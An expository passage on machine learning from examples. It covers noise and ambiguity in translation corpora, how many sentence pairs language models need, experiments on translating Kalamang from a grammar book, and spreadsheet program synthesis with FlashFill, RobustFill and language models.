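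Even a consistent error does little harm if it affects only inputs that the system won't receive later. Pairs with the same English sentence on both sides also train the system to copy, but an equal amount of them lowered the score only to 26.9, because the test sentences were all in German. When half the corpus had French in place of English, only 6.7% of the output was French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the subject matter, since the French pairs came from a different kind of text and the test sentences were more like the clean corpus.

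### One sentence with two correct translations

A translation system can learn something a client doesn't want even from a corpus without errors. German has a familiar and a formal way to address one person, "du" and "Sie", where English has only "you", so "Can you help me?" can be "Kannst du mir helfen?" or "Können Sie mir helfen?". Suppose a corpus of business letters contains the English sentence 100 times, 80 with the formal translation and 20 with the familiar one.

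The first word determines whether the translation is formal or familiar, because "Sie" follows "Können" and "du" follows "Kannst". As with the whippet labels, the network's probabilities come to match the shares in the training data, here 0.8 for "Können" and 0.2 for "Kannst". The system picks the most probable version, which is the formal one, so the familiar version never appears in the output even though it made up a fifth of the corpus.

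A client who runs an app for teenagers wants "du". The system cannot infer this from the input, and a million more pairs from the same letters would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Choosing the most common answer protects an image classifier from scattered wrong labels, but here it discards a correct translation because it is less common.

The same thing happens with gender. "My doctor called" is "Mein Arzt hat angerufen" if the doctor is a man and "Meine Ärztin hat angerufen" if she is a woman. The human translator may have known the doctor's gender from the rest of the document, but the sentence pair records the choice without the reason for it. A system trained on such pairs will tend to use whichever form is more common in them. Giving the system more of the document helps if the added text indicates the doctor's gender. Otherwise, somebody has to provide that information.

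### Required terms and rare names

Companies often require one particular translation of a term where ordinary usage allows several. *Salute the Classic* (2024) shows how much the choice depends on the training corpus. It fine-tuned Llama-2, a 2023 language model, on German–English pairs from different fields and had each version translate the same sentence about storing pipettes in their "Folienverpackung". The human reference translation uses "foil package". The version trained on medical text produced "foil pouch", the one trained on software text "slide pack", and the one trained on film subtitles "slide wraps". For a client who insists on "foil package", even "foil pouch" would be wrong.

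One remedy is to give the system a list of terms and their required translations along with the text. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) tried this with small general-purpose language models. The models used the required translation about 40–55% of the time when the listed terms were specialised, and 77–96% of the time when the list contained words drawn at random from the text. The random words were mostly everyday ones, for which the models would probably have chosen the listed translation anyway.

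A year later, *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reported that a model trained partly on examples of terminology use had a success rate of 94.2%, only 2.2 points below the human reference translation. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the earlier test required an exact match and the later one also accepted inflected forms.

A terminology list is less useful if it gives several translations for the same term. For these cases, *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) looked for translations in which an editor had replaced a wrong term, and trained a model on both the wrong and the corrected versions. Unlike an ordinary sentence pair, these examples show which plausible translation the client rejects.

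The corpus may contain no examples of a rare word. Koehn and Knowles found that their German-to-English network correctly translated 60.1% of the words it had never seen. Many of these were names, which it could copy piece by piece. Unfamiliar verbs were riskier. In one German sentence, the police closed in on a man ("einkesselte"), but the network's fluent English translation had them stabbing him.

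Language models did not immediately solve the problem of rare words. In *Salute the Classic*, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs correctly translated about 35% of words that occurred only three or four times in the corpus, compared with 42% for a conventional translation network trained on 10 million pairs. The Llama-2 model also left such words out more often.

### How many pairs language models need

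Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, some of which happens to contain passages in two languages. *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) cites earlier work by Briakou and colleagues that linked this bilingual text to models' ability to translate. Without it, models could no longer translate between English and languages with non-Latin scripts.

Qorib and colleagues tested what happens when a model's training data includes very little such text by accident. They trained small models, with 1.1 billion parameters, on mostly English text and added tens of millions of English–Indonesian and English–Chinese sentence pairs. A model trained with each sentence next to its translation scored 21.95 BLEU from English into Indonesian, compared with 1.98 for a model trained on the same sentences with the pairs separated.

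Another of their models was given sentence pairs only at the end of its training, and only from English to Indonesian. It scored 44.19 in that direction, about level with a specialised translation system of similar size. From Indonesian to English it scored 0.07, worse than a model trained without any pairs, so it had learned nothing usable about the reverse direction from the one-way examples.

A larger model that already knows both languages may need very few pairs. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 on 32 pairs, three or four for each of ten translation directions between English and other languages. It did as well as or better than three general-purpose chat models of about the same size. They also scored it with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that they report on a scale from 0 to 100. Increasing the number of pairs from 32 to 1,024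 raised the average score by about 2 points, and increasing it to 75,000 added only another 0.5.

So few pairs can hardly have taught the model to translate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pairs mainly showed it which task to do, and *TopXGen* (2025) explains the early gains in its own fine-tuning the same way. The model can still get the task wrong. After fine-tuning only on translations into English, it often repeated the English source when asked for another language, as if the task had been to write English.

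Training on too many pairs can make a language model worse at translation. In *Salute the Classic*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 translated German into English best after training on 100,000 pairs and did worse after 5 or 10 million. The 13-billion-parameter version was best with 10,000, the smallest number tried, and fell from 43.6 BLEU to 40.0 with 10 million. This may be because training on so many pairs disrupts what the model had learned from general text.

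For well-resourced languages, users of current models may not have to supply any pairs. The small, 4-billion-parameter models in the Lingua Custodi experiments had competitive COMET scores before any fine-tuning for translation, though their developers may well have included translations in their training. *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that a few pairs in the prompt are enough for high-quality translation in such languages. It also found one case where using the same good pairs for every sentence gave much worse results than using none. Longer prompts still help with languages that models have seen little of. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) found gains up to 1,000 pairs.

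Developers who want the best quality still use far more:

- *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (2025) fine-tuned a system for many languages on about 196,000 pairs in total, with 1,000 for each language that its main source did not cover.
- *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) tried 100,000 to 500,000 pairs per language pair, with translations by GPT-4o, and saw diminishing returns beyond 400,000.
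- *Omnilingual MT* (2026) started fine-tuning from a set of about 600,000 examples in ten languages, a quarter of them translations.
- *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes 200,000 training steps with 64 examples each. That comes to 12.8 million examples, counting any repeats and some general instructions.

Developers chose these numbers of pairs and may have used more than they needed. People produced some of the pairs for TranslateGemma, a translation model built on Google's Gemma 3, and another language model produced the rest. After fine-tuning, its developers trained it further to score well on several automatic measures of translation quality, at least one of which ignores the reference translation, so at that stage the model was learning from a score as well as from examples.

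A company that wants translations in its own wording may need more pairs than one that only wants good translations. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites one company setting in which fine-tuning on stored past translations required at least 5,000 examples.

### Noise in fine-tuning

Recent results on noise seem to conflict. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which filtering out noisy translations mattered more than anything else. Qorib and colleagues found that filtering changed most of their scores only slightly, although it removed more than 70% of the Indonesian pairs and about a quarter of the Chinese ones.

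Their one large gain was from English into Chinese, where the score rose from 9.62 to 24.20. The model trained on unfiltered pairs already scored 32.61 in that direction with five examples in the prompt, and filtering did not improve on this. So the noise probably made the task less clear without doing much damage to the model's knowledge of Chinese.

The kind of noise matters in translation too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced 20–40% of the French translations in an English–French set with unrelated French sentences. Models that could already translate lost little from these scattered errors. At the worst of the three noise levels tested, Llama-2 fell from 51.95 BLEU to 49.95, and the much smaller Qwen2 fell from 44.80 to 42.44. GPT-2, an older model that scored only 5.08 with clean pairs, dropped to 1.84.

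Zhu and colleagues tested systematic errors by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 1,024 English sentences paired with word-for-word German translations made by a program. The model then translated literally from German into English as well, turning a sentence that meant "I find that really annoying" into "The find I honestly said very annoying." Word-for-word translations into Hausa, a language the model handled poorly, did less harm. Zhu and colleagues think the model's Hausa was too weak for it to learn the flaw, whereas it could pick up the pattern quickly in German. They saw signs of the damage with as few as 32 pairs.

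## Translating Kalamang: example sentences against a grammar book

A language model already proficient in two languages may need only a few dozen sentence pairs to start translating between them, but models have almost no proficiency in Kalamang. Around 130 people speak the language, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. About 3,000 Kalamang sentences have English translations, far too few for ordinary translation training.

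The linguist Eline Visser wrote a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, published in 2022, and a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions. The grammar explains the language and illustrates it with over a thousand translated sentences, so a model could learn Kalamang from the explanations, the examples, or both. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of the world's languages have a dictionary and a grammar. Most languages have very few translated sentences, so if explanations were enough, models could learn to translate many more of them.

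### The benchmark and its human baseline

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave models Visser's grammar, a word list and some extra sentence pairs in the prompt, and asked for translations between Kalamang and English. A person who did not speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials. The models produced usable translations but did not match the person, and a follow-up by Google's Gemini team in 2024 had the same outcome, as Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) report in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*.

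Aycock and colleagues find the human baseline somewhat flawed because the person could have learned from the test sentences while translating them. In the Gemini team's study, the same person also rated the models' translations alongside their own. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. Above all, the model received explanations and examples together, so a good score did not show which had helped.

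### Splitting the book

A translated sentence in Visser's grammar has three lines. The middle line is a gloss, which gives the meaning or function of each part of the Kalamang sentence. "The dog has bitten the fish" looks like this:

| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | bite |

"OBJ" marks the fish as the object of the sentence, and "IAM" marks something that has already happened.

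The explanations are prose written for linguists. One passage explains that "lenget" (villager) comes from "leng" (village) and takes the ending "at" when it is the last word of an object. The Kalamang sentence printed below it, translated as "He gathered the village people", contains "lengetat", so the same fact appears as both a rule and an example.

Aycock and colleagues separated the two kinds of text. The translated sentences, together with some translated words and phrases, came to about 18,000 words, and the explanations to about 81,000. The separation was imperfect because the explanations also mention Kalamang words and their meanings, as the passage about "lenget" does.

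They gave the parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that can fit the whole book in its prompt. They merged the two test sets into one set of 100 sentences and used it to test translation in both directions. They scored the translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one.

| Contents of the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
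|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Examples as printed, with glosses | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with glosses, each line labelled | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 900 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

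The explanations helped, but a word list one-ninth as long helped more with translation into Kalamang and about as much with translation into English. When given only the explanations, Gemini translated "one hundred" in one sentence but left "walorkawat", the word for coconut leaf stems, in Kalamang.

The best score for translation into Kalamang came from the shortest useful prompt. For each word in the sentence to be translated, a program found five example sentences containing similarly spelled words. These prompts averaged less than 1% of the book's length. At least in this direction, choosing relevant examples worked better than supplying everything Visser had written.

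### Where the gain of 0.7 comes from

The paper's main finding is that adding explanations to the examples raised the score by only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English. The two figures use different versions of the examples, and the table shows how the score changes from each version to the whole book.

| Version of the examples | Into Kalamang | Into English |
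|---|---|---|
| Without glosses | +7.8 | +1.3 |
| As printed, with glosses | +3.6 | −0.3 |
| With glosses and labels | +0.7 | +1.6 |

For each translation direction, Aycock and colleagues compared the whole book with whichever version of the examples scored highest. This is a fair test of how well a model can translate from examples without explanations. It is less suitable for measuring what the explanations add, because the book contains the examples as printed. Only the comparison with the printed examples isolates the effect of the explanations, which is a gain of 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang.

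A gain of that size may be noticeable. Aycock and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of people agree on which of two systems is better once their scores differ by 3.05 points, though this was for chrF, an older version of the measure that ignores whole words. But labelling the lines of the examples as Kalamang, gloss and English gained 2.9 points without any explanations. This was almost as much as the gain from 81,000 words of explanation, even though the labels add no new information about Kalamang. No prompt combined labelled examples with the explanations, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

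Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary. They measured what share of the different words in the correct translations also appeared in the prompt. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book contained 45.7% of these words, the printed examples 41.4% and the explanations 35.0%. Across all their prompts, this share accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English.

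Vocabulary probably explains only part of the gap. In the published figures, the score for translating into Kalamang rises by roughly 0.4 points for each extra percentage point of vocabulary. The whole book's extra 4.3 percentage points would then account for less than 2 points of the 3.6-point gap. The rest could be help from the grammar, or it could be chance, since there were only 100 test sentences.

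The explanations may therefore have helped a little with translation into Kalamang, which is a weaker conclusion than the headline figure suggests. For translation into English, there is no sign that they added any benefit beyond that of the printed examples.

### Glosses are explanations too

The comparison also counts glosses as part of the examples, although a gloss contains a linguist's analysis. Like the explanation, the gloss "fish=OBJ" shows that "at" marks an object, but it does so where the ending occurs.

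Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 26.6 to 33.7 with glosses and labels. The score of Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 7.3 to 20.3. The glossed version also split the words into parts, which may have contributed. The glosses made almost no difference to Gemini's translations into English. Gemini and Llama may therefore have benefited from grammatical information attached to examples, even though they got little from it as separate prose.

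### Other languages and a smaller network

The evidence against the prose explanations is stronger for Guarani, a South American language that Gemini already knew to some extent. On a test of 1,012 sentences, Gemini scored 26.6 translating into Guarani with no help, 25.8 with a grammar book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only its explanations. For Nepali, which Gemini knew better, none of these prompts changed the score by more than a point.

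One Kalamang sentence, which means "He has a kidney disease," shows how an explanation can make a translation worse. Given the examples, Gemini translated it as "He is sick", which is close, but given the whole book, it wrote "He/She is not sick." Grammar books often write "he/she" to show that a pronoun can mean either, and Gemini seems to have copied the convention.

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation network with 1.3 billion parameters, on the roughly 1,200 example sentences without glosses. Training took an hour on one graphics processor. The network scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but it was worse into English, at 28.6. With 400 more sentence pairs, it reached 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

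### A grammar made of exact rules

Visser's explanations are hard to apply because the reader has to find the relevant passage and work out what it means for a particular sentence. Petty and colleagues tested whether models can translate using a grammar that leaves no room for interpretation. They generated pairs of artificial languages, each pair with a list of rules that fully defines how to translate between them.

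One kind of rule covers sentence structure. For example, a verb that comes before its object in the first language comes after it in the second. The other kind pairs two invented words, such as "rutsal" and "bodnodfuwtad". The model received all the rules and one sentence to translate, with no example sentences, and its answer counted as correct only if every word was right.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
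|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 98% |
| 837 | 91% | 58% |
| 4,037 | 75% | 8% |
| 8,037 | 49% | 1% |

GPT-5 also did worse on longer sentences. Its accuracy fell from 95% on the shortest (around five words) to 73% on the longest (around 37 words).

Petty and colleagues conclude that models can translate from a description of a language without example sentences, contrary to what Aycock and colleagues found. The two results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. The larger grammars in Petty and colleagues' test differ from the smaller ones mainly in vocabulary, and every vocabulary rule pairs a word with its correct translation, which makes it a one-word example of the task. GPT-5 therefore had a complete dictionary, while Visser's explanations contained only about a third of the Kalamang words that Gemini needed.

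GPT-5's mistakes also came mostly from vocabulary. It often chose the wrong word from the target language, left a word untranslated or dropped one. Few mistakes came from word order. With the largest grammar, accepting the right words in any order would have raised its accuracy only from 49% to 56%.

Verb endings that change with the subject, as in "I open" and "she opens", seemed to cause far more trouble. With the smallest grammars, GPT-5's accuracy was almost 100% when neither language had such endings and only 40–45% when at least one did. But GPT-5-mini scored almost identically on these sentences, even though it was much weaker with large grammars, so some of the difficulty may come from how the test was built or scored.

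The artificial languages also show that translations with errors can score high on chrF++. With the largest grammar, GPT-5 scored 91 but got fewer than half the sentences completely right. Kalamang translations that score in the thirties can therefore contain a great many errors.

### Training a model to use the prompt

Another possibility is that models could use a grammar if trained to. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on eleven low-resource languages and language varieties. Each prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, a few sentence pairs and, where available, two passages from a grammar book.

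They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on the correct translations. They trained another by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote out its reasoning and a translation and received a reward equal to the translation's chrF score. The table shows average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, when the prompt contained all the materials. The five unseen languages are Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin.

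| Version of Qwen3-4B | Four Romansh varieties used in training | Five unseen languages | Kalamang alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 18 | 26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60 | 9 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 | 35 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on the training languages but made the model worse at four of the five unseen ones. It probably taught the model the translations, whereas reinforcement learning could also reward the model for making better use of the dictionary and sentence pairs in the prompt. When Šnajdr and colleagues removed these materials, reinforcement learning lost most of its advantage on unseen languages.

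Even the model trained with reinforcement learning gained little from the grammar passages. Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training and the test, leaving out one kind of material each time. The score for translation into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the sentence pairs and only 1.5 without the grammar. The score for translation into English fell by 0.2 points without the grammar.

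However, this was not a very good test of the explanations. A program chose the two passages by comparing their spelling with the sentence's. That works well for finding a dictionary entry, but a passage can share many letters with a sentence and still be irrelevant to its structure.

### Putting each rule where it applies

In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the need to search for the right rule. They studied translation into English from Xibe, spoken by about 30,000 people in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken by about 5,000 people in Nepal. Experts had already annotated sentences in both languages to show what each word does and which other word it belongs to.

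A program turned these annotations into a step-by-step guide for each sentence. The guide starts with individual words and combines them into phrases and then into the whole sentence. Whenever a step involves an ending or construction, the guide includes its grammar rule. It leaves blanks for the meanings, which the model fills in as it goes. In the comparison condition, the model received the same dictionary entries and rules as a plain list.

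The guides helped five of the six models on nearly every measure and had mixed effects on the smallest. For Chintang, they raised the chrF score of Qwen3-8B from 20.8 to 31.2 and that of Gemma 4 31B, the largest model tested, from 31.6 to 36.5. Gemma's average score for preserving meaning, as rated by another language model, rose from 43 to 65 out of 100. The gains for Xibe were mostly smaller.

Besides rearranging the rules, the guides included the experts' analysis of the sentence, such as which noun was the object of which verb. The plain list had no such analysis. So the improvement shows what a model can do once someone has produced a correct analysis.

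Pei and colleagues trained models on completed guides so that the models could write the guides themselves. The models quickly learned the format but often misjudged the structure of a sentence or chose the wrong meaning for a word. For Chintang, Qwen3-8B reached a chrF score of 25.1 after this training and 25.5 after further reinforcement learning, compared with 31.2 when it was given guides in the prompt. Pei and colleagues note that they could run only limited reinforcement learning, so better results may be possible.

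### Is the limit in the explanations or the reader?

Explanations of grammar can't teach vocabulary. Nothing about dogs makes "bal" the Kalamang word for one, so no general rule can replace the dictionary entry. Learning several thousand common words takes several thousand pairs of words and meanings, for a person as well as a model. A person who had read only Visser's explanations wouldn't know what "walorkawat" means either. The need for these pairs accounts for much of the advantage that examples and word lists have in these experiments.

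Grammar is different, because one rule about objects covers every sentence that has an object. Here the limit seems to be mostly how well the model can use the rules. GPT-5 followed rules about word order without any example sentences, and the models that Pei and colleagues tested did better when each rule came with an analysis of the sentence. Models did badly at finding the right rule and working out how it applies, which a grammar book leaves to its readers. Pei and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who also found that retrieving the right rule was a bottleneck and that models struggled with complex rules.

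If the problem is the model's ability to use the grammar book, better models should learn more from the same book. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on large grammars makes this plausible. Aycock and colleagues tested the whole book only on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so their result is weak evidence about 2026 models. The human baseline doesn't show how much the explanations helped, since the person also had examples and a word list.

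The form of the explanation matters too. Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's prose with a list of standard grammatical features, such as whether a language has definite articles. Gemini was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it had both this list and the examples, scoring up to 3 percentage points higher than with the examples alone. The list also helped slightly with writing glosses, a task on which Gemini had done worse with the whole book than with only its examples. For translation, the list's effect was small and inconsistent.

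Aycock and colleagues recommend that people documenting a language with limited time collect translated sentences if the aim is machine translation. Their own figures are a reason to gloss some of those sentences too, at least for translation into the language, where glosses helped most.

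## Spreadsheets and grid puzzles: exact rules from a few examples

A rough translation from Kalamang can still be useful, but software that fills in a spreadsheet column of surnames from its first few entries has to get every other row exactly right. An ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to produce the missing half of another pair exactly. With so few examples, errors have little chance to cancel out, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions the learner starts with.

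### A small language for editing text

In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) set out to replace the experts who answer questions on Excel help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract a code from each line of text. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", and the second worked outwards from the first hyphen. Each failed on a kind of line the user hadn't mentioned yet. The third program worked, by looking for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens.

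A stricter program that accepted only digits might have worked just as well on this spreadsheet, so the user had no reason to care which of the two the expert chose. This task is easier than most in machine learning because the program only has to be right for the rows in the spreadsheet, and the software has access to all of them from the start.

Gulwani built an add-in to do the expert's job, and the method became FlashFill, a feature of Excel. It writes programs in a small language made for editing text. Each program builds its output by joining pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input. The program can locate the text to copy by counting characters from either end of the input, or by what surrounds it, such as "just before the first digit". It can repeat a step, for example to collect the capital letters of "International Business Machines". It can also handle rows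 differently depending on, for example, whether a date contains slashes or dots.

Gulwani deliberately kept the language small. A pattern can't contain alternatives, such as "a comma or a full stop", because the software could then no longer search all the patterns quickly. The language also can't express some tasks, such as turning a date into a day of the week, which requires knowledge of the calendar.

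### Keeping every program that fits

Suppose the first row contains "Rosa Klein" and the user types "Klein, R." next to it. A program could produce "Klein" by copying the second word, the last word, everything after the space, or the last five characters, or by inserting the same fixed text in every row. The rest of the output is similarly ambiguous. The nine characters of "Klein, R." can also be cut into consecutive pieces in 256 ways (2^8, since each of the eight gaps can be a cut or not), so a huge number of programs fit this one example.

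FlashFill's method keeps every program that fits the examples without listing each one. A nine-character output has only 45 stretches of consecutive characters, and the software works out the possible sources of each stretch once. For a copied stretch, it stores the ways of locating the start separately from the ways of locating the end. With 30 ways for each, it stores 60 descriptions instead of 900 combinations.

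When the user adds a second example, the software builds a second collection of programs the same way and keeps those in both. If no program is in both, it splits the examples into groups and looks for a condition on the inputs that distinguishes them. It tries to use as few groups as possible, because giving every example its own group would fit the examples perfectly but give no guidance on new rows.

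The software then has to choose among the programs that are left, so Gulwani ranked them by simplicity. The ranking prefers:

- copying text from the input to printing fixed text;
- one long copied stretch to several short ones;
- locating text by its surroundings to counting characters;
- broad kinds of character, such as "letters", to narrow ones, such as "capital letters".

This ranking is the prior, and it puts "print Klein" and "copy the last five characters" well below "copy a word". Gulwani admits some of the choices are subjective but says they worked well in practice.

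### A middle name separates two programs

Two of the better programs for the Klein example differ only in whether they take the second word or the last word as the surname.

| Input | Second word, then first initial | Last word, then first initial |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa Klein | Klein, R. | Klein, R. |
| Paul Okafor | Okafor, P. | Okafor, P. |
| George Ciprian Necula | Ciprian, G. | Necula, G. |

Both programs would fit any number of further examples like Paul Okafor. The row with a middle name, which comes from one of Gulwani's test cases, rules out the first program once the user types "Necula, G.".

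The ranking alone might not have settled this. Gulwani doesn't say in his description whether counting words from the left is simpler than counting them from the right, although the ranking does favour rules tied to the start or end of the text, which would help a version of the last-word program. The add-in instead highlights cells for which the remaining programs give different outputs. It would highlight the one in Necula's row, so the user would know to check it.

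Gulwani's test case also includes "Dr. Eran Yahav" and "Bill Gates, Sr.". To handle these names, the software found a program that takes the word before a comma as the surname, or the last word if there is no comma, and skips a first word that ends in a dot. That program would turn "Vincent van Gogh" into "Gogh, V.", because no example has a surname of more than one word.

### How many examples it took

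Gulwani tested the add-in on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team. A column usually had one to three formats, and if the user started with an example of each, one round was typically enough. Otherwise it typically took two or three rounds of correction, and never more than four. No problem needed more than ten examples. These are the developer's own tests, and he chose the language after studying similar problems, so they show how well the method works when its prior suits the task.

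These are still far fewer examples than a learner might need in the worst case. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) counts about 30 million possible pieces in a similar language. Even for a program with a single piece, the bound that links rule length to sample size requires about 400 random examples to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. But that bound allows for wrong rules that fail on only one row in 20. Most wrong text programs fail on nearly every row, because they could produce the exact string only by accident, so one example eliminates almost all of them. The ranking and the user's corrections deal with the rest.

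A program can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web pages with the number of visits to each, and wanted only the visits to pages in a folder called "pictures". He gave some examples, and the add-in filled in the column correctly. The add-in's language could not search for the word "pictures", so the program counted slashes, which worked because the addresses of picture pages in this list had six slashes and the others had fewer. The program would have missed a picture page stored one folder higher, but the user would have had no reason to suspect this because the column was correct.

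### One typing error

Suppose the user mistypes the second example as "Necual, G.". It is now very unlikely that any program fits both rows, so the software puts them in separate groups and looks for a condition that distinguishes them. Word count works, since Necula's row has three words and Klein's has two. The program would then handle two-word names correctly but get every name with a middle name wrong.

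Gulwani's prototype could detect a mistake in an example when the rows had the same format, because no condition then separated the mistaken row from the others. In one session, a user typed "Kimberley" for "Kimberly" in one of three examples. The software couldn't find such a condition, so it tried leaving that row out. A single program then fitted the other two examples, and the software asked the user to check the third and suggested the corrected spelling.

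Devlin and colleagues tested how well the Excel 2016 version of FlashFill handled errors in the examples. They used 205 real spreadsheet tasks, gave each system four examples per task, and counted a task as solved only if all six further outputs were exactly right. With clean examples, FlashFill solved 92% of the tasks, but Microsoft had developed it on these same tasks. They then inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in the examples. One or two wrong characters made FlashFill practically useless, and they summarize its success rate with noisy examples as 6%.

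Their own system, RobustFill, is a neural network that reads the examples and writes a program. They trained it on 256 million randomly generated programs with four examples each, since only a few hundred real tasks were available. It also solved 92% of the tasks when the examples were clean and it could propose 1,000 candidate programs. With noisy examples, its accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each wrong character, and the summary figure for accuracy with noise is 80%.

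Devlin and colleagues made the system tolerant of errors in two ways. They put typing errors into the training examples, and they had the system choose the program whose outputs needed the fewest character changes to match the examples, instead of requiring an exact fit. For the mistyped "Necual, G.", the last-word program's output needs two character changes and the second-word program's needs six, so the system still correctly chooses the last-word program.

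An image classifier tolerates wrong labels because it learns from many other labels. RobustFill has only four examples, but a mistyped output still contains mostly correct characters, and those are enough to identify the program. A Microsoft blog post by Singh, Devlin and colleagues shows an example in which "Uesato" is mistyped as "Useato" in a list of names. The method would have more trouble with an error that matched a different plausible program, such as typing the middle name instead of the surname. The tests didn't cover errors of that kind.

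Other methods choose the program with the lowest loss, which depends on how often the program disagrees with the examples. According to *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), some of these methods guarantee a limit on the error rate if the noise is limited, whereas purely neural methods don't guarantee that the program is correct.

### Writing a rule or writing the answers

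Devlin and colleagues also trained a network to write the missing outputs character by character, without a program. It got all six outputs right on 53% of tasks, compared with 81% for a network with nearly the same design that wrote programs.

A network that writes programs can produce many bad ones as long as it also produces a good one, because each program can be run on the examples and discarded if it gets them wrong. The network that wrote answers directly had no way to check them, and generating more candidates didn't help.

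The two networks also failed differently. The network that wrote answers got only some of the outputs right on 33% of tasks, compared with less than 10% for the network that wrote programs, because a program applies the same rule to every row. In a long column, errors in every row are usually easier to notice than a few scattered among correct answers.

### Language models on the same tasks

*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) found that language models did poorly without fine-tuning, even though they were trained on far more code than FlashFill's designers could build into its language. Li and Ellis then fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter coding model on problems that another language model had generated from a small set of hand-made ones. On PROSE, a difficult public set of text-editing tasks, the fine-tuned model solved 82% and Excel's FlashFill solved 33%.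 FlashFill's 92% on the tasks it was developed on was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on others.

The fine-tuned model wrote programs in Python, which makes more tasks possible. Given examples that turn "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California", it wrote a program containing a list of American states, which it had learned in training. FlashFill would have needed an example for each state.

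The model still depended on checking its guesses. It almost never wrote a correct program on the first attempt and typically needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes on a graphics processor. It wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the PROSE tasks, six percentage points more than it solved. On the tasks that made up the difference, it returned another program that also fitted the examples. A better way of choosing among the programs, or one more well-chosen example, might have solved these tasks.

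Fine-tuning also gave the model a prior that suited some tasks better than others. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version solved 76% of held-out PROSE tasks after training on problems generated from other PROSE tasks. When Li and Ellis generated the training problems from an easier set, it solved 59%. Letting the model practise on the new kind of task, without showing it any correct programs, recovered some of the loss.

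*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test with 1,114 hidden Python functions taken from programming exercises. A model started with ten examples and could ask for the output on inputs of its choice, up to 30. It could also submit up to two programs for checking, and if a program was wrong, the model received an input on which that program failed. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7% and looked at an average of 16 examples.

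Showing the model the function's name raised this to 59.5%. A name such as "is_palindrome" is a very short description of the task, and all 18 models did better when they were given the name. GPT-4o went from 28.7% to 37.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably score much higher.

### Asking for the most useful example

The weaker models in CodeARC used nearly all their 30 examples and still failed most of the time. Part of the problem may have been which examples they asked for. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, developed a method for choosing them, which works like this:

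1. A language model writes many programs that fit the examples so far, and the method gives each one a weight according to how plausible the model finds it.
2. The method runs the programs on a set of possible inputs and picks the input on which they disagree most usefully.
3. The user, or some other source of correct answers, gives the output for that input.
4. The method discards the programs that got it wrong and repeats the process. It stops when programs with the same behaviour make up more than half of the remaining weight.

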